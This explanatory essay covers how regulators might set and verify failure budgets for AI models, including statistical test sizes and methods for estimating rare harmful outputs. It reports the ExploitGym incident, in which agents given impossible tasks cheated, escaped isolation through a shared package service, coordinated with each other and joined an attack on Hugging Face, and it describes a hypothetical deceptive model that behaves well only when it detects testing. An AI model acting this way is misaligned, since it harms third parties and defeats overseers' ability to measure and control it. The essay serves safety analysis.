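In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well models can break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied their software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently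 to learn how the test would score them.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them ran without the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. This looks like a systematic fault with a recognisable trigger. When the research model couldn't solve a task, it tended to look for a way to cheat, and many copies had such tasks at the same time.

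The behaviour then spread through the message board. METR examined 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part to help the others. METR also thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. An analyst who multiplied one agent's estimated harm by 700 would have missed this.

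The share of agents that joined, 700 in 1,200, leaves out the many agents that never found the board, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents, for example, those 700 would have been 3.5 percent of them. METR also relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records, and it expects some errors remain.

A regulator would have to decide whether to count this as 700 failures or one. Counting 700 could exceed a budget per agent-hour many times over. Counting one would match how aviation treats failures with a shared cause, but a single log entry would not show how large the failure was.

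The incident also shows how an error budget might have helped. OpenAI says in its technical report that one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board around late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. A rule that halted all such tests after one unauthorised exchange between agents would have removed that choice, but only if somebody had already defined such exchanges as failures.

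### Limits that weigh large accidents more heavily

Safety regulators in some industries use a frequency-number curve to limit how often accidents of each size can be expected. For each number of deaths N, the curve shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the curve for a facility such as a chemical plant has to stay below it.

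When both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the line determines how strictly the regulator treats large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, which the Dutch nuclear formula uses, it must be a hundred times rarer.

Such a limit allows one of the two models with the same average and rules out the other. Suppose each failure kills one person. The model with independent failures causes about one death a year, and never ten in one accident, so the Dutch formula doesn't restrict it. The model with a possible shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing about 1,000 people, which is a million times the 10⁻⁹ that the formula allows. Spreading the users over ten independent models would give a 1 in 100 chance each year of about 100 deaths, still 100,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷.

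A regulator using the Dutch formula would worry more about falling satellites hitting aircraft than hitting people on the ground, even though the FAA report puts expected casualties in 2035 at 0.61 on the ground and 0.084 in aircraft, a ratio of about seven to one. People on the ground would mostly be hit one at a time, whereas the figure for aircraft comes from a 0.0007 chance of bringing down an airplane with about 120 people on board.

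Critics can object that a life lost in a large accident is worth no more than one lost in a small accident. A regulator with a limited safety budget might save fewer people by concentrating on disasters. The usual reply is that a disaster does further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying trust in institutions. This is a reason to give large accidents some extra weight, but it isn't enough to decide between a slope of −2 and a gentler one.

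For AI, a regulator would also have to define what counts as one accident. If the same fault fatally poisons 1,000 patients in different cities over a year, death records will list 1,000 separate cases. The curve limits such a fault only if the regulator groups deaths by cause. The developer is best placed to find the common cause but has a reason not to look for it.

### Harm that can happen only once

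A tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years makes sense as an average if there will be many years and society can recover after each catastrophe. Some harms that people fear from AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, could happen only once. After such a harm, there would be no good years to balance the bad one and no chance to tighten the budget.

The arithmetic still gives a probability. If the yearly chance p stays constant, the chance that the catastrophe happens within T years is

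1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

A yearly risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about a 1 percent chance over a century and 63 percent over 10,000 years. With any constant yearly risk, the total probability approaches certainty if the risk continues long enough. A regulator who wants to limit a harm that can happen only once therefore has to choose a total probability for the whole period and divide it among the years.

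If the period has no end, the yearly limit has to keep falling. For example, a regulator could allow 0.5 percent in the first year and halve the limit every year after that, so the total would never exceed 1 percent. But if use also doubled every year, the budget per query would have to fall to a quarter of its previous value each year, and after ten years it would be about a millionth of its starting value.

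## Could anyone show that a model meets its budget?

Testers could show that a model fails on fewer than one query in a billion if they could define the failure and grade billions of answers. No method that anyone has checked could show that it fails on fewer than one in nine quadrillion, the strictest budget in the earlier example. Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures that take less work, but for realistic harmful answers they have checked these estimates only down to failure rates of around one in 100,000.

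### How many trials a budget requires

Suppose a model fails on a share p of queries. The chance that it gets through n queries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough queries to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A budget of 10⁻⁹ therefore requires about 4.6 billion queries without a failure. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 6.6 billion queries in total to reach the same confidence.

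The next table applies the 95 percent rule to the earlier budgets per query and converts the results into ChatGPT traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day.

| Tolerance | Failures that do the harm | Budget per query | Failure-free queries needed | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths a year | One in a million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 27,000 | 1 second |
| 100 deaths a year | One in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 million | 16 minutes |
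| 100 deaths a year | All | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 27 billion | 11 days |
| One catastrophe in 10,000 years | One in a million | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 27 billion | 11 days |
| One catastrophe in 10,000 years | One in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 27 trillion | 30 years |
| One catastrophe in 10,000 years | All | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 27 quadrillion | 30,000 years |

A test that allows no failures often rejects models that meet their budgets. If the test is designed to give 99 percent confidence, a model with exactly the permitted failure rate passes 1 percent of the time, and a model with half that rate passes 10 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate about 44 times lower than its budget allows. A regulator could reject fewer good models by running a longer test and allowing a few failures.

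Levy and Perl use a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for their automatic brake. They say it lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, but they don't give the result. The inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to fall below the true one:

n = ln(1 / 0.01) / (2 × margin²)

With a margin of 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, or 500 million times as many as the failure-free test needs. At a million images a second, the failure-free test would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test 73,000 years. The Hoeffding test needs so many trials because the inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, however widely it varies, and so takes no account of how rare failures are.

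Levy and Perl's method also does not require waiting for failures. It fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in its best wrong answer, then calculates the failure probability from the tail of the curve. In a check on language models with simulated typing errors, the method estimated that 94.44 percent of answers would stay the same, and the exact figure was 94.61 percent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a budget of 10⁻⁹.

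All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the test queries represent real use. A million queries that paraphrase the same 1,000 questions may provide little more evidence than the 1,000 questions alone. If the test includes nobody with failing kidneys, it provides no evidence about the advice such people will get.

Testing a budget of 10⁻⁹ would take 4.6 billion queries, which is less than two days of ChatGPT traffic, so computing power is not the main obstacle. The testers would also have to grade every answer, and a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in a million would report 4,600 false failures.

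### Why testing could not certify flight software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure, which is 1.1 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

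Butler and Finelli also asked whether a record of past repairs could shorten the testing. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

Some of this difficulty doesn't carry over to AI. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight system, whereas an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model. A flight computer also handles ten or more inputs a second, so the limit for a ten-hour flight becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If a system received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the same target would require only 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot with a budget per query is closer to the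 slow system, but the number of trials needed still grows as the budget shrinks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that reliability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that engineers more often struggle to demonstrate the reliability than to achieve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, though it also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

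A clean record proves little on its own. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, then by Bayes' rule the chance of surviving another t hours after T hours without a failure is T / (T + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%.

Engineers can raise that chance with evidence from outside the test, such as a mathematical proof that part of a program is correct or years of experience with a similar system. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a model never fails in a certain way, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it fails that way once in a million queries. Ten million failure-free queries would nearly rule out the bad case. But if the bad case is a failure once in a hundred million queries, the same test lowers its probability only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, so the engineers' confidence still rests almost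 entirely on what they believed before the test.

Those beliefs deserve some suspicion. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". AI developers have weaker grounds for confidence than most engineers, because they can prove little about how a learned model works, and a new model may do things its predecessor never did.

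### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a test of limited size. They use the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which can be measurable even if the model has refused the query every time so far.

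In a larger set of queries, the highest elicitation probability is usually higher too. Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look for the score that only one query in n exceeds. For the riskiest queries, the scores fall close to a straight line:

ln(1 / n) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to a larger n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples, justifies this approach.

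In an invented example, testers try 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above 10⁻⁴·⁵, and one in 100,000 should have one above about 10⁻³·⁴, or one harmful answer in 2,400 tries. The testers can make this estimate without seeing any harmful answers in ordinary sampling.

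Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen risk level, and the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer when each is asked once. The last, called aggregate risk, is the closest to a failure budget because small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

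Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They forecast from at most 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with what happened in larger sets. The next table gives their average errors as factors, alongside those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

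| Forecast | Typical error of the method | Typical error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk level | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell-curve method, so it tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

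Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The typical error for the worst query was only a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, although a model may behave differently when acting as an agent.

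The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The forecasts also assume that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they don't account for attackers who adapt. A developer that relied on them would need to aim for a risk far below its budget, since even a typical error in forecasting aggregate risk is a factor of 20.

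### Estimating a single rare answer

Several other groups estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 313 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always output the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

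To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then draw k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = (1 / k) × Σ h × P(answer from original) / P(answer from unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. This check is weak at the bottom of the range, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 37 percent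 chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples.

In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a version of itself that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often the blends complied with a harmful request, then extended the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct counting. However, they tested only how well the method separated requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would answer less often. A method can do this well and still estimate the failure rates inaccurately.

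*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method, which doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses the model partway through many answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the rest. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is correct on average. For a small model that writes children's stories, one version of the method estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million direct samples.

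The match looks better than it is, because the million samples contained only about 13 toxic stories and the separate estimates behind the average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10⁻⁵. By Liu and colleagues' measure, this version needed about half as many samples as direct counting. Another advantage for regulators is that they can reuse old samples if they change their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues did this with a broader definition of "toxic", their best versions gave estimates within 3 percent of the direct count, while methods tuned to the original definition gave estimates up to about 60 percent too low.

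*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the lowest probabilities. It estimates how often an even smaller story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. A program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and favours versions that are harder to read. It then corrects the estimates for that preference. In one story it found, a rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the text soon breaks down into dozens of repetitions of "ru".

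The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives the rarest stories a probability of one in a hundred trillion, estimated from eight million generated texts. Direct sampling of about four million stories can't confirm that. Dorman and colleagues say their estimates for the rarest stories might change substantially with more computing, but are "likely of the right order of magnitude". The method also works best with a score that rises gradually as failure approaches. Readability has such a score, but an agent either plants malicious code or doesn't, so testers would have to invent a gradual score for that failure.

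Only one of these projects confirmed probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In 2024 ARC, an AI alignment research group, compared several methods on events whose true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, it had established by direct sampling. But the models had at most four layers, and each event was the choice of a single token.

| Work | What it estimated | Lowest probability | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
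| ARC | One token from a tiny model | 10⁻⁹ | Direct sampling |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers from small chat models | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 samples per request |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Harmful answers from a small chat model | About 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 samples per request, ranking only |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories from a tiny model | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About a million samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful answers from a small chat model | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 10,000 samples per request |
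| Dorman and colleagues | Hard-to-read stories from a tiny model | 10⁻¹⁴ | No direct check at that level |

Only the loosest budget in the earlier example, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per query, is within the range that researchers have checked for harmful answers. The catastrophe budget of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ is below even the lowest unconfirmed estimate.

Testers can estimate lower failure rates by multiplying how often a dangerous request occurs by how often the model fails on it. If one query in a million is about a certain poison, and the model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 such cases, these requests contribute 10⁻¹⁰ failures per query overall. Testers can measure both numbers without sampling billions of queries, but they have to know which requests are dangerous. If a fault also affects ordinary questions about gardening, the estimate omits those failures.

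### What monitoring after release adds

Real use provides more trials than any laboratory, and they are representative by definition. If a tolerance allows F failures a year, about 3 / F years without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the model meets it. Confirming a tolerance of 100 fatal failures a year takes eleven days without one, but confirming a tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years takes 30,000 years without one. Monitoring therefore works only for harms that society accepts several times a year.

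The evidence also arrives only after people have been exposed. A model that exactly met the budget for everyday deaths would kill about three people during those eleven days, and a model ten times worse would kill about thirty. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a model in stages, but a smaller release yields evidence more slowly.

Somebody also has to notice the failures. If the developer learns of only one fatal answer in a hundred, eleven days become three years. The developer usually won't know that share, so it can't tell whether a month without reports means that the model is safe or that people died and their families never learned what the chatbot said.

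Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead track the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecast how much longer the release can continue at low risk. This might reveal a dangerous trend before the model gives its first harmful answer, but the developer would have to analyse users' queries and know which behaviour to look for.

### When the evidence no longer fits the model

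Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates a system or its conditions of use change. A service with 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic would take three years to gather 27 billion queries, and the developer would probably replace the model long before then. The developer could combine the records of successive versions, but only by assuming that no update introduced a new fault, which is what the test is meant to check.

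A model can also become less safe without being updated if people start using it differently. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. If a new way of phrasing prompts makes one query in 1,000 fail 10,000 times as often, the average failure rate rises elevenfold.

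The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. ARC describes an AI equivalent, a deceptive model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of test queries and never fails on those, but otherwise fails once in a million queries. Testers would measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, which is a hundred times too low, and more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

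This worry has a basis in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently acted on the fact that they were in a test, although this did not make them behave better.

ARC hopes to study a model's internal workings to estimate how likely it is to fail in ways that testers can't trigger. Its example is a hash function, a program that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but you can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the scrambling as random. A similar calculation might one day detect a model that waits for a secret signal before misbehaving. So far, ARC's methods of this type have been less accurate than importance sampling, even on tiny models.

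### Can several modest safeguards add up to one very safe system?

Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can't establish low enough failure rates for avionics software. But a system may not need software that reliable if something else catches its failures. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers, and has a monitor that stops suspicious sessions. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three miss the same request once in a billion times. Testing each safeguard to 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600 trials, or roughly 14,000 for all three, while testing the combined system directly would take 4.6 billion.

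The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If one dangerous request in 10,000 uses a rare dialect that none of the three safeguards can interpret, all three will fail together at least once in 10,000 requests, which is 100,000 times the calculated rate. A test of 4,600 requests has a 63 percent chance of containing no request in that dialect, so each safeguard could easily pass its own test.

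Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. The evidence on AI also gives reason to doubt independence, since even programs that AI agents wrote separately failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

Testers can drop the assumption by measuring each safeguard only on the requests that got past the earlier ones:

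P(all three fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed) × P(monitor fails, given that both failed)

This formula is always true, but collecting the cases takes many requests. If the model fails on one dangerous request in 1,000, testers need 4.6 million requests to find 4,600 failures on which to test the filter. To find 4,600 failures that also get past the filter, they need 4.6 billion requests, as many as for a test of the whole system. They could collect harmful answers with fewer requests by using an unsafe version of the model, as long as those answers resemble the ones the real model would give.

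Layers of safeguards are more convincing when at least one is too simple to share the others' weaknesses. For example, an ordinary program can cap an agent's payments, and the cap holds whether the agent misreads an invoice, follows a criminal's instructions or recognises that it is being tested. But nobody knows how to write an equally simple program that recognises dangerous medical advice.
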